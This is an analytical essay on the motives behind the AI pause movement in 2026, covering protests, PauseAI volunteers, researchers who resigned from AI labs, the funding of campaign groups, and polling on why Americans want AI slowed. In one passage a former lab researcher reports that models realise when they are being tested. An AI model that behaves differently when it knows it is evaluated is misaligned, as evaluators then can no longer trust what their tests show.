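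The early signatories were also mostly experts, many of whom the institute had invited personally. They are a different group from the people who protest outside OpenAI. No similar study of protesters or campaign members seems to exist, so what we know of their motives comes from news reports and from what they write about themselves.

### The San Francisco protests of 2026

Stop the AI Race, a group led by Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, organized the largest of the reported protests. In March 2026 he said that nearly 200 people had marched with him to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. On 11 July he led a bigger march from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) puts the crowd in the hundreds. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) puts it at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind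 offices demanding AI regulation* repeats a lower estimate from the San Francisco Chronicle.

The group's one demand of the companies is that the head of every major lab publicly promise to pause developing frontier models if all the other major labs credibly do the same. This addresses the companies' main excuse, since a lab that made the promise would never have to stop alone. Trazzi told the Los Angeles paper that the companies weren't evil and that the trouble was the race between them, though he also led the crowd in chanting expletives about Altman and Amodei.

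The people behind him mentioned rising rents, lost jobs, damage to the environment and existential risk, according to Financial Express. One sign read "Survival over profits". Another read "Stop slop", a reference to low-quality AI content, and whoever carried it may have been more concerned about that than about existential risk. Aleesa Carbo, a student at Johns Hopkins University, was there because even the researchers who build these models don't fully understand them. She was also on a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. A pause might help her career, since the protest's organisers want labs to move staff into safety work during one. But many of the fellowship's graduates go to work for companies such as Anthropic, which would be training fewer models.

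Later in July, a smaller group gathered outside Anthropic and promised to come back every day until the company met its demands. One of them, Hunter Glenn, closely fits the description critics give when they say the movement is about jobs. The Los Angeles Times article *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* reports that he was a copywriter whose employer laid him off soon after it started using AI tools. Nobody told him AI was the reason, but that was his impression. He said the threats to jobs "are very real", but that he worried more about the threat to civilisation and to people's quality of life.

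The pause he was asking for, like the one in the 2023 letter, wouldn't bring anyone's job back, which is some evidence that he wasn't acting out of self-interest. Still, he is one man whom one reporter happened to quote, and by September Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) was calling him an organiser. An organiser knows what message his campaign is trying to spread. Losing his job may also have made him readier to believe other bad things about AI, perhaps without his noticing.

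A rally at Google's headquarters that same month is more informative, because people who feared for their own jobs asked their employer for money and protection in case they lost them. More than 4,500 Google workers had signed a petition for voluntary exit packages and guaranteed severance pay. Dan Freedman, a software engineer and union member, said he was worried that AI might get good enough at his job to replace him. The Los Angeles Times also mentions other groups in the area that focus on job displacement, so a protester who cared only about work had a better option than a march about extinction. This is only one rally, but it is what we would expect if the two movements wanted different things.

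By September the crowds had shrunk. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen people at the rally on the 17th, outside a software conference that drew around 43,000, while Africanews reported dozens. The marchers wanted the city to declare a local AI state of emergency and called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered a nationwide protest in October from outside OpenAI's headquarters.

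Popularity is not an obvious motive for marching with two dozen people past a conference of 43,000, but making friends can be one. PauseAI openly lists "a social bonding experience" among its reasons for protesting, and most protests and churches offer the same thing. People who come partly for the company can still believe what their signs say.

### What PauseAI's volunteers want

The best estimate of what motivates ordinary members comes from a founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher who has been writing to politicians since early 2025. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI article from the summer of 2026, he guessed that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. He saw a real danger that PauseAI could become a general anti-AI group. When politicians or journalists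 bring up data centres, he and his colleagues try to stick to the facts and steer the conversation back to extinction.

This is only one man's impression of a small national chapter, but he had no reason to invent something so embarrassing for a director to say. If he is right, the critics are partly right too, because many members do come for other reasons. But the leaders in Australia are trying to get people who complain about jobs and electricity to talk about extinction, rather than using extinction as a cover for those complaints. Another commenter said that PauseAI in Britain behaved quite differently. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, welcomes anyone who wants a pause for any reason, including artists worried about copyright and actors worried about digital copies of themselves.

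The same discussion covers another Australian co-founder, a volunteer who works in IT automation and spent about six hours on a first email to a politician. The first meeting went badly, and the politician's staff claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer feels unsuited to advocacy by temperament and skill. It's hard to find a selfish motive for this work, unless the satisfaction of doing what seems right counts as one.

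### People who left AI companies

Evenings and weekends are a modest price. Some people have given up, or risked, a good deal more.

PauseAI says that Hinton quit Google in May 2023 to warn about existential risk, which is roughly right. On 1 May he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. He was correcting a New York Times article which, he thought, implied that he had left to criticise the company. But he was 75 and said he was getting too old for technical work, so he might well have retired soon anyway. He had already made plenty of money, and what he gave up was harder to measure. He said that a part of him now regretted his life's work, which a scientist is unlikely to say lightly.

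Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk. He left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times put the value of his shares at about $1.7 million, and he said they made up around 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox published an article about these agreements, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested shares, so Kokotajlo kept his. But he couldn't have known that when he refused, so his willingness to risk the loss is still evidence about his motives.

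Coxon's resignation in September 2026 got far more attention. He was a 27-year-old Cambridge graduate who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI for three years before moving to Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left after four months. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, so he left with none. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

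Journalists were impressed. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasted Coxon with researchers who had quit other companies over safety, and claimed that most of them had cashed out their stock first. Mills had written, more cautiously, that their stock had presumably vested by then. Neither article states how much Coxon gave up. He would have owned much less stock than colleagues who had been there for years, but Anthropic went public ten weeks later, and Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) notes that most of those colleagues had just become multimillionaires. If Coxon had wanted only money, he would have stayed until the company went public.

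He did keep his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November, he called them "blood money" but said he still had them because "I like money, bro." The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that people ridiculed him online and that a few days later he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

His critics can point out that he promised the money only after ridicule had made keeping it embarrassing, and that he hasn't said who will get it. Nobody can check whether he keeps his promise until he sells, and OpenAI may not go public before 2027. He also hopes to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in AI safety, so he may end up giving money to the kind of organisation that could employ him. But he told an audience at Stanford that he liked money, which someone only pretending to be good would hardly have done. And as long as he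 owns the shares, he stands to lose money if governments take his advice, because slowing OpenAI down would probably make it less valuable.

Coxon also said things that weakened his own story. He told Mills that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Someone who wanted to spread as much fear as possible would have left out the first point. He also thought the word "doom" was "kind of silly". Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, complained that Coxon had left people anxious without telling them what to do. That is a little unfair, because Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* says that he called for companies to coordinate and suggested that a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary, although ordinary readers can't do either themselves.

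Staying at an AI company reveals little about a person's motives, though critics sometimes ask why nearly everyone else stays if the danger is so great. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger went on working there. He may think he can do more about the problem from the inside, and he may also want to keep his shares. Outsiders can't tell which from his decision to stay.

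A few pause advocates who never worked for these companies, and so had no shares to refuse, have gone on hunger strike. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people resist AI systems, includes the case of Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike against Anthropic to demand that it pause work on artificial general intelligence until safety measures and regulation were in place. Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. A hunger strike is painful and pays nothing, but it brought Trazzi press attention, and a year later he was leading marches. He may have expected some of these benefits.

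### The rewards of advocacy

Advocates can gain a lot from warning people. The most obvious reward is attention. Coxon was almost unknown before 8 September, but two days later his post had more than 150 million views, and he was soon speaking at Stanford. Books can bring money and status, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025, became a bestseller. A young researcher who is worried about AI can now build a career on that worry, with fellowships, conferences and colleagues who are also worried and would be puzzled if he stopped.

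The sums that donors give to campaign groups differ enormously.

| Group | Documented money | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | $600,000 in total since 2023 | The group's own figure |
| Center for AI Safety | About $5 million in 2022 and $4 million in 2023 | General-support grants announced by the foundation Open Philanthropy |
| Future of Life Institute | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 | Politico, on a gift from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum |

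PauseAI says that it has used its $600,000 to build a presence in more than 15 countries. That comes to less than $200,000 a year, which is too little to make anyone rich. It would pay for one engineer at a frontier developer, and perhaps not a very senior one. The group gave the figure while asking for donations, so it had a reason to stress how little it had, and the total doesn't include PauseAI US.

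The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, received a gift of $665 million. That can pay for a lot of salaries, advertisements and grants, and it makes the picture of penniless campaigners fighting giant companies look rather selective. The gift was in cryptocurrency whose value swung widely, so the institute may have ended up with less. Even so, its staff would find it awkward to announce that AI was fairly safe. Donors who fear AI give money to people who share that fear, and an organisation that became less worried would probably find it harder to raise funds. This can have an effect without anyone lying, because over the years worried people get hired and reassured people leave.

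But donors' interests don't always match the cause they pay for. Tallinn, who helped set up the institute, also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A ban on superintelligence, which the institute now demands, could cost him a fortune. And the people who have the most to gain from a career in AI safety could usually earn more by making AI more capable. The engineers whom PauseAI wants to stop have, in its phrase, "million-dollar paychecks". So money is a poor explanation for why a talented programmer would become an advocate, though it better explains why someone who has been one for ten years doesn't change his mind.

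Fame can also be a strain. When the news agency AFP met Coxon outside Anthropic's offices in November, its reporter thought the intense media attention had worn him down and noticed that he occasionally stared into space. He said he was more scared about the state of the world than troubled by the turbulence in his own life.

### What a costly choice can prove

Giving something up is evidence of sincerity because insincere people seldom do it. Suppose 100 researchers warn the public about AI and half of them mean it. One in five of the sincere researchers would give up a large sum of money over the issue, but only one in fifty of the insincere ones would. Of the eleven who would give up the money, ten would be sincere.

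| | Makes the sacrifice | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **50 sincere researchers** | 10 | 40 |
| **50 insincere researchers** | 1 | 49 |

Eleven researchers make the sacrifice, and ten of them are sincere, so seeing someone make it raises the chance that they are sincere from 50% to about 91%. Of the 89 who don't make it, 40 are sincere, so its absence lowers the chance only slightly, to about 45%. Coxon's resignation is therefore fairly strong evidence of sincerity, while Hubinger's decision to stay is only weak evidence against it.

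The result depends on the sacrifice being real. If a resignation reliably led to fame and a well-paid job elsewhere, more insincere people would resign. If ten of the 50 insincere researchers resigned, the same number as among the sincere ones, a resignation would be no evidence of sincerity. Coxon could have guessed that his post would get some attention, though probably not 150 million views, and he said he was very surprised by everything. Kokotajlo's refusal is harder to explain this way, because in April 2024 he had good reason to think he would simply lose the money.

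None of this makes the warning true. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgment Day would arrive on 21 May. Hardly anybody doubted that he meant it. He went to Times Square to wait, and nothing happened. People act on what they believe, so we can't tell from a frightened researcher's resignation alone whether the fear is justified.

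Being fairly sure that someone is honest can help indirectly, because we can then treat what he says as a real report of what he saw and thinks. That report is as informative as his knowledge of the subject allows. Fitzpatrick had no special access to God's plans, but Coxon had spent more than three years inside two of the leading AI companies. When he told Mills that models realise they are being tested, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", he was describing something he had watched happen.

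In his most famous sentence, he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was no marketing stunt. That is partly a claim about what his colleagues believe. He was in a good position to know, he gained little by saying it, and Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him. It counts strongly against the theory that everyone at these companies is only pretending to be afraid.

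Having worked on pretraining makes someone only somewhat better at forecasting whether AI could kill us all by the end of the decade. In November Coxon told AFP that there could be highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027 if AI systems take over AI research and nobody understands them. He may be right, but other people who know just as much about pretraining think he's wrong, and some of them have given up nothing because they see no reason to.

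## Why members of the public want AI slowed down

Coxon left Anthropic without his shares, and Trazzi went without food outside Google DeepMind. Most Americans who want AI slowed down have only said so to a pollster, so we can't judge their sincerity by what they gave up. There isn't much reason to doubt it, though, since they gain nothing by misleading a polling firm. Critics instead dispute their reasons, and some think they are worried about work and would lose interest in slowing AI down if jobs were safe. To test that, we need to know how the same people answered questions about jobs and about slowing AI down, but most published polls report the answers to each question separately.

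### The polls of autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, adds that 27% thought the speed was "about right".

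The same people rated possible government priorities on AI. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said this of protecting workers. Roughly half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

A week earlier, from 16 to 18 September, CBS News and YouGov had surveyed 2,051 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents preferred to slow it down, which is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a pause. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with slowing down unless China slows down too.

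In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that autumn, which asked about a slowdown more directly, 55% called a slowdown in AI development a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing. About a third gave neither answer.

ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which The Pulse of NH reprints in full, reports that 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. That is a lot of people for such an extreme outcome, but they may have meant different things by "high risk". One person may call a 5% chance of extinction a high risk, while another may use the term only for something she expects to happen.

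Public support for slowing AI down predates the events of 2026. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, collected polls on the subject in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). In the oldest relevant one, a YouGov poll from August 2023, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down. In an Ipsos poll of March 2026, 66% of Americans agreed that the development of AI needs to slow down. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% told Fox News in January that AI was moving too quickly, and 33% that the pace was right.

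These figures don't form a trend, because each pollster asked a different question. People tend to favor slowing down more often when asked whether they agree that AI "needs to slow down" than when they can also answer "about right". Reuters/Ipsos has asked about worry more consistently. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that 73% were worried about the increased use of AI in June 2026, up from 68% in 2023. So most of the public was already worried in 2023, when few people had lost work to AI and no AI agent had broken into another company.

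### How much two answers must overlap

Among 100 adults who match the AP-NORC results, 80 rate human control as highly important, and 80 say the same of protecting workers. Only 20 don't rate human control highly, so at least 60 of the 80 who rate protecting workers highly must rate both highly. All 80 would if the same people gave both answers.

The same reasoning works for any two answers from one group of people. The smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, or zero if the result is negative. The largest is the smaller of the two percentages.

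| Two answers | Shares | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control and protecting workers are both highly important (AP-NORC) | About 80% and 80% | 60% | 80% |
| AI is developing too fast; protecting workers is highly important (AP-NORC) | 64% and about 80% | 44% | 64% |
| High risk of hacking; high risk of many lost jobs (ABC) | 73% and 65% | 38% | 65% |
| High risk of many lost jobs; high risk of extinction (ABC) | 65% and 33% | 0% | 33% |

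The first row is bad news for anyone who wants to divide the public into people who care about jobs and people who care about keeping control of AI. A clear majority care about both. (Wanting human control isn't the same as fearing extinction, since somebody may simply want a person to decide on her loan.)

The totals in the second row are consistent with a strong link between thinking AI is moving too fast and putting a high priority on workers, no link, or a link in the opposite direction, so the row supports the critics less than it seems to. At least 44 of the 64 people who think AI is moving too fast (69%) put a high priority on workers, but so do about 80% of all adults. If exactly 44 of the 64 do, then all 36 of the remaining adults do too, and the people who think AI is moving too fast care less about workers than everyone else does. If all 64 do, then only 16 of the remaining 36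 do, or 44%.

ABC's figures for jobs and extinction leave the overlap between the two views even less certain. Everyone who sees a high risk of extinction may also expect many jobs to disappear, or nobody may hold both views. The pollsters also put several questions to only half of their sample. If the questions about jobs and extinction went to different halves, nobody answered both, and even the raw data couldn't show the overlap.

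In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity to extinction, and 6% listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, published in the online magazine The Argument). A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't list AI, which leaves about 2% who did both.

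If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect 27% of that 6%, or 1.6% of voters, to give both. The real figure is hardly higher, and rounding could account for the difference. So voters who expected extinction were about as likely as anyone else to treat AI as a top issue. Of the 6% who did, roughly two-thirds didn't think extinction was likely, so they must have had other reasons.

"Don't care" is a harsh summary, though, because the voters could name only two issues. Someone who can't pay the rent may name prices and health care even if she thinks AI could kill her grandchildren. Still, the result suggests that agreeing with an alarming statement about AI is a poor guide to how much the danger matters to a voter's politics.

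### Job worries and support for restrictions

CBS News has found a link between worry about jobs and support for restricting AI. In the September poll, concern about AI taking jobs was "especially pronounced" among people who think the government should restrict the use of AI rather than promote it. CBS News (2026) had found the same link in a March survey of 2,500 adults, in which people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were relatively more likely to want restrictions. CBS suggested that the wish to restrict AI "perhaps naturally follows" from that expectation.

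One belief may lead to the other, but the same link would appear if the influence ran the other way, or if a third attitude produced both. CBS also found in September that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Distrust of the companies may lead someone both to believe every bad forecast about their products and to want the government to restrain them.

Suppose 100 people distrust AI companies and another 100 trust them. In the first group, 80% expect AI to destroy jobs and 80% want restrictions; in the second, both figures are 40%. Suppose also that within each group, people who expect job losses are no more likely than the others to want restrictions. If a pollster combines the two groups, people who expect job losses will still be more likely than the others to want restrictions.

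| | Want restrictions | Don't want restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| **120 people who expect job losses** | 80 (67%) | 40 |
| **80 people who don't** | 40 (50%) | 40 |

In this example, a newspaper could accurately report that people who fear for jobs are far more supportive of restricting AI, but reassuring them about jobs would not change anyone's mind.

Distrust of the companies is widespread. In a poll of 13 to 15 May, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies and developers were trying to do by encouraging the use of AI. 78% said they were trying to replace human workers, and the same share said they were trying to give themselves more power. By the calculation above, at least 56% must have said both. Many of these people also credited the companies with good aims, since 71% said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Critics of the pause movement who treat "AI is coming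 for our jobs" as a purely economic complaint may be overlooking people's resentment of the companies.

Differences between the political parties also suggest that worries about work don't fully explain why people want AI slowed down. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control, so neither priority can explain much of that 22-point gap. The parties differed more over environmental harm. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater economic inequality, while 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Democrats may also dislike the present pace partly because President Trump is in charge, as 92% of them disapproved of how he was handling AI.

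The reasons people give also depend on which options a pollster offers them. RealClearPolling describes a survey in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job loss. Jobs would presumably have ranked much higher if electricity had been left off the list. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) describes a May 2024 survey in which 1,330 American adults rated eight possible outcomes. They worried most about realistic fake photos and audio being used to influence an election, followed by fraud with AI-generated calls and messages. Losing a satisfying job to AI ranked below both.

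Letting people answer in their own words avoids this problem. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed the building of data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their views, 28% mentioned damage to the environment, 15% the effect on their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and the industry, and 10% the cost of utilities. Job displacement isn't among the reported reasons. The survey asked about buildings, though, and a noisy building nearby makes people think of water and electricity more readily than of losing their careers. But data centres are the part of AI that voters have had the best chance to stop, and in November they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting them. Opposition of this kind would probably continue even if the news about jobs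 were good.

### What predicts support for slowing or banning AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to explaining support for a slowdown. It uses a survey of 1,099 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, education, income and other respects, from May to July 2023. People rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. Three statements measured support for slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. Three others were about bans on AI smarter than humans, on the data centres needed to train it, and on sentient AI.

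Average support was 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for the bans, a little above the neutral point of 4. The researchers asked about regulation with two opposing statements. Agreement averaged 4.90 with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 with the one that began "I oppose", which is equivalent to 4.60 in favour when the scale is reversed. So some people may have tended to agree with whatever they read, but most of the support remained when the wording changed.

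The researchers then calculated how well each attitude predicted support, holding constant the other attitudes and people's age, sex, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| An increase of one standard deviation in | Change in support for slowing AI | Change in support for bans |
|---|---|---|
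| Perceived risk from AI | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for slowing or banning AI. Someone who rated the risk 1.6 points higher than another person with otherwise similar views and background would rate their support about 0.8 points higher for slowing AI and about 1 point higher for bans. Personal characteristics alone explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to 28% for slowing and 20% for bans, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46% for both.

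People who trusted the government more wanted more regulation, which makes sense because there is little point in asking a government for rules you expect it to handle badly. So someone can be very worried about AI and still not ask for a slowdown. *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, CBS News' report on the May poll, suggests that many people are in this position.

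These results support pause advocates' claim that people want AI slowed because they think it's dangerous, but less strongly than they first appear to. Bullock and colleagues take the risk questions to be mostly about safety, but the answers may also reflect worries about jobs. The measure combines four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, and future generations. None of them mentions work, but a bookkeeper who expects software to replace her could easily agree that AI may harm her personally, and she would then count as worried about risk.

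The result doesn't support the extinction theory either. The statement about extinction got the lowest average of the four, 3.86, slightly below neutral, while the one about harm to future generations got 5.07. The survey therefore shows that people who expect harm from AI want it slowed down, but not what kind of harm they have in mind. It also can't show that expecting harm makes people support a slowdown, as the researchers acknowledge. Some people may first decide that they dislike AI and then agree with anything bad about it.

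Older adults in the 2023 survey were slightly more likely than younger ones to support both slowing and banning AI. Many of them had retired or soon would, so fear for their own jobs probably doesn't explain the difference. Level of education made no difference to support.

By 2026 young people had become more worried about AI than older people. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about its pace than people over 60. Gallup (2026) found that views of AI, including its effect on jobs, had worsened most among young adults, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Gen Z was the most pessimistic about jobs. We would expect this pattern if worry about work had become a stronger reason for wanting AI slowed, since young people were trying to start careers just as employers began to use it. But the pattern isn't proof, because young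 people also have longer to live with AI's other effects.

### Experiments on job loss

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Chance decided who read which message, so the experiment could show the messages' effects. Three groups read that experts expected advances in AI and robotics to make it possible to replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and said whether they supported policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

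UC Merced reports that the forecasts hardly changed support for the policies. Taken together, they made people modestly more concerned about unemployment caused by technology. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because people found it easier to believe than a warning that AI would transform work within two years.

People who read the forecasts became more worried about jobs but didn't ask for more limits on automation. This counts a little against the critics, because we might expect support for limits to rise if worry about jobs made people want AI restrained. But the forecasts increased worry so slightly that the experiment could easily have missed an effect on support for limits. Suppose they raised worry by a tenth of a standard deviation, and each full standard deviation of worry raised support by half of one. Support would then rise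 by 0.05 standard deviations. With four groups of about 610 people, random variation alone would typically produce a difference nearly that large between the readers and the control group.

Menon and Zhang were also testing whether an earlier date alarms people more than a later one, which is a different question from whether job loss matters to them at all. Someone who made up their mind about automation years ago may see no reason to change it when an expert revises the date.

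Bullock and colleagues cite another experiment, a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko, that had a clearer effect on views about policy. Presenting AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. This is direct evidence that the thought of lost jobs can make some people favour rules. They might have responded the same way to a message about fraud or extinction, so the study doesn't show that jobs are the main reason people want regulation.

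Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about AI and found that those about jobs and children were more likely than those about extinction to get people to act. This helps campaigners choose a message, but it does not show that people worry less about extinction. A message can fail to move people because they already believe it or because they think they can do nothing about it.

A more direct test would give one group an article about job loss, another an article about extinction, a third both and a fourth neither. Everyone would answer separate questions about whether to slow the use of AI at work and whether to slow the training of more powerful models. If the article about jobs increased support only for slowing AI at work, and the article about extinction only for slowing training, pollsters who ask just whether AI is moving "too fast" would be mixing two demands.

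### One's own job and everybody else's

People who worry about AI and jobs may fear for their own work or for other people's. A graphic designer might expect to be sacked in the spring, while her retired father fears that a whole generation won't find work. The critics usually mean that people present self-interest as concern for humanity. That accusation fits the designer better than her father, who has no job to protect and whose worry about other people's work is no more selfish than a worry about their lives. If pollsters ask only whether AI will eliminate many jobs, they can't distinguish the two.

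People's answers differ a good deal when pollsters ask separately about AI's effects on them and on society. In CBS's September survey, more workers thought AI would make their own jobs easier than thought it would make them harder, but they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. ABC found that 50% thought AI was good for them personally, while 42% thought it was good for society. Lange and Rozen report that in June, half of Americans feared AI could put someone in their household out of work. This question falls between the personal and the social, since a mother who fears for her son's job has a personal stake even if her own job is safe.

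The most detailed figures on people's own jobs come from Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They surveyed 25,146 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. When they asked people to estimate the percentage chance of losing their own job to generative AI within two years, the average answer was 20%. That average doesn't cover the whole sample, because they left the question out of the first wave, asked only people who used AI at work in the next four, and asked everyone only in the last.

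Workers' estimates also varied widely. Those who used AI on the job gave an average of 25%, and those who didn't gave 18%. Yet roughly half of all workers put their own risk below 5% (53% of non-users and 40% of users). A smaller number with high estimates pulled the average up, including the tenth of users who thought they were more likely than not to lose their jobs. Since 65% of adults in the ABC poll saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, a fair number of people apparently expect others to lose their jobs but not themselves.

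Hartley and colleagues found no significant fall in job openings or rise in layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI, so they examined whether people's fear came from using it. Among workers in similar occupations, each extra ten hours a week of AI use was associated with a 3.2 percentage point increase in the perceived risk. Nearly half of the less fearful users had AI help with their writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful ones, who were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics or designing technology. The researchers think people who watch AI do the central part of their job learn that it could replace them, while people who use it to tidy up a report find that it helps them work faster.

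The people who use AI most are also the most afraid of losing work to it. If people wanted AI slowed to protect their own jobs, we would expect these users to be among the keenest on slowing it down, but other surveys suggest the opposite. In the 2023 survey, people with more exposure to AI were less likely to support slowing it down, at least before Bullock and colleagues took trust into account. Palm and colleagues found that people who used a tool such as ChatGPT were more supportive of further AI development, by 0.86 points on a seven-point scale, even with education, income and attitudes to science held constant.

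The most likely explanation is that people who use AI see more of both its benefits and its threat to their jobs, and that for many of them the benefits outweigh the threat. People who already liked AI were also more likely to start using it. The surveys were conducted separately between 2023 and 2026, and nobody answered both a question about the chance of losing a job and a question about slowing AI down. Among regular users, those most afraid for their jobs may still be the ones who most want a slowdown.

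Some people can't easily separate their own worries either, so a poll that allows only one answer would miss part of what concerns them. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. But when he talked about human control, he brought up *The Terminator*, the film in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it.

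## Whether the warnings go beyond what experts believe

Theusch got his idea of out-of-control AI from a film. Most people cannot check such an idea themselves, so they rely on researchers. Critics say the researchers who warn of extinction claim far more than their colleagues believe.

People exaggerate a risk if they give it a higher probability than the evidence supports, present a guess as a certainty, or claim that experts agree when they don't. Somebody can do one of these without the others. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 99% may admit that hardly anyone agrees with her, and one who puts it at 5% may wrongly claim that the whole field agrees with him.

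After Coxon resigned in September 2026, several well-known researchers told the public how worried they were. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton, who defended a figure of 10% in his BBC interview, added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Soares went furthest, calling the death of everyone on the planet "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse,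 according to some researchers*.

Journalists can add their own exaggeration. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article attributes Hubinger's estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gives the deadline as "this decade". Hubinger was one researcher, and the ten years in the estimate run from September 2026 to 2036.

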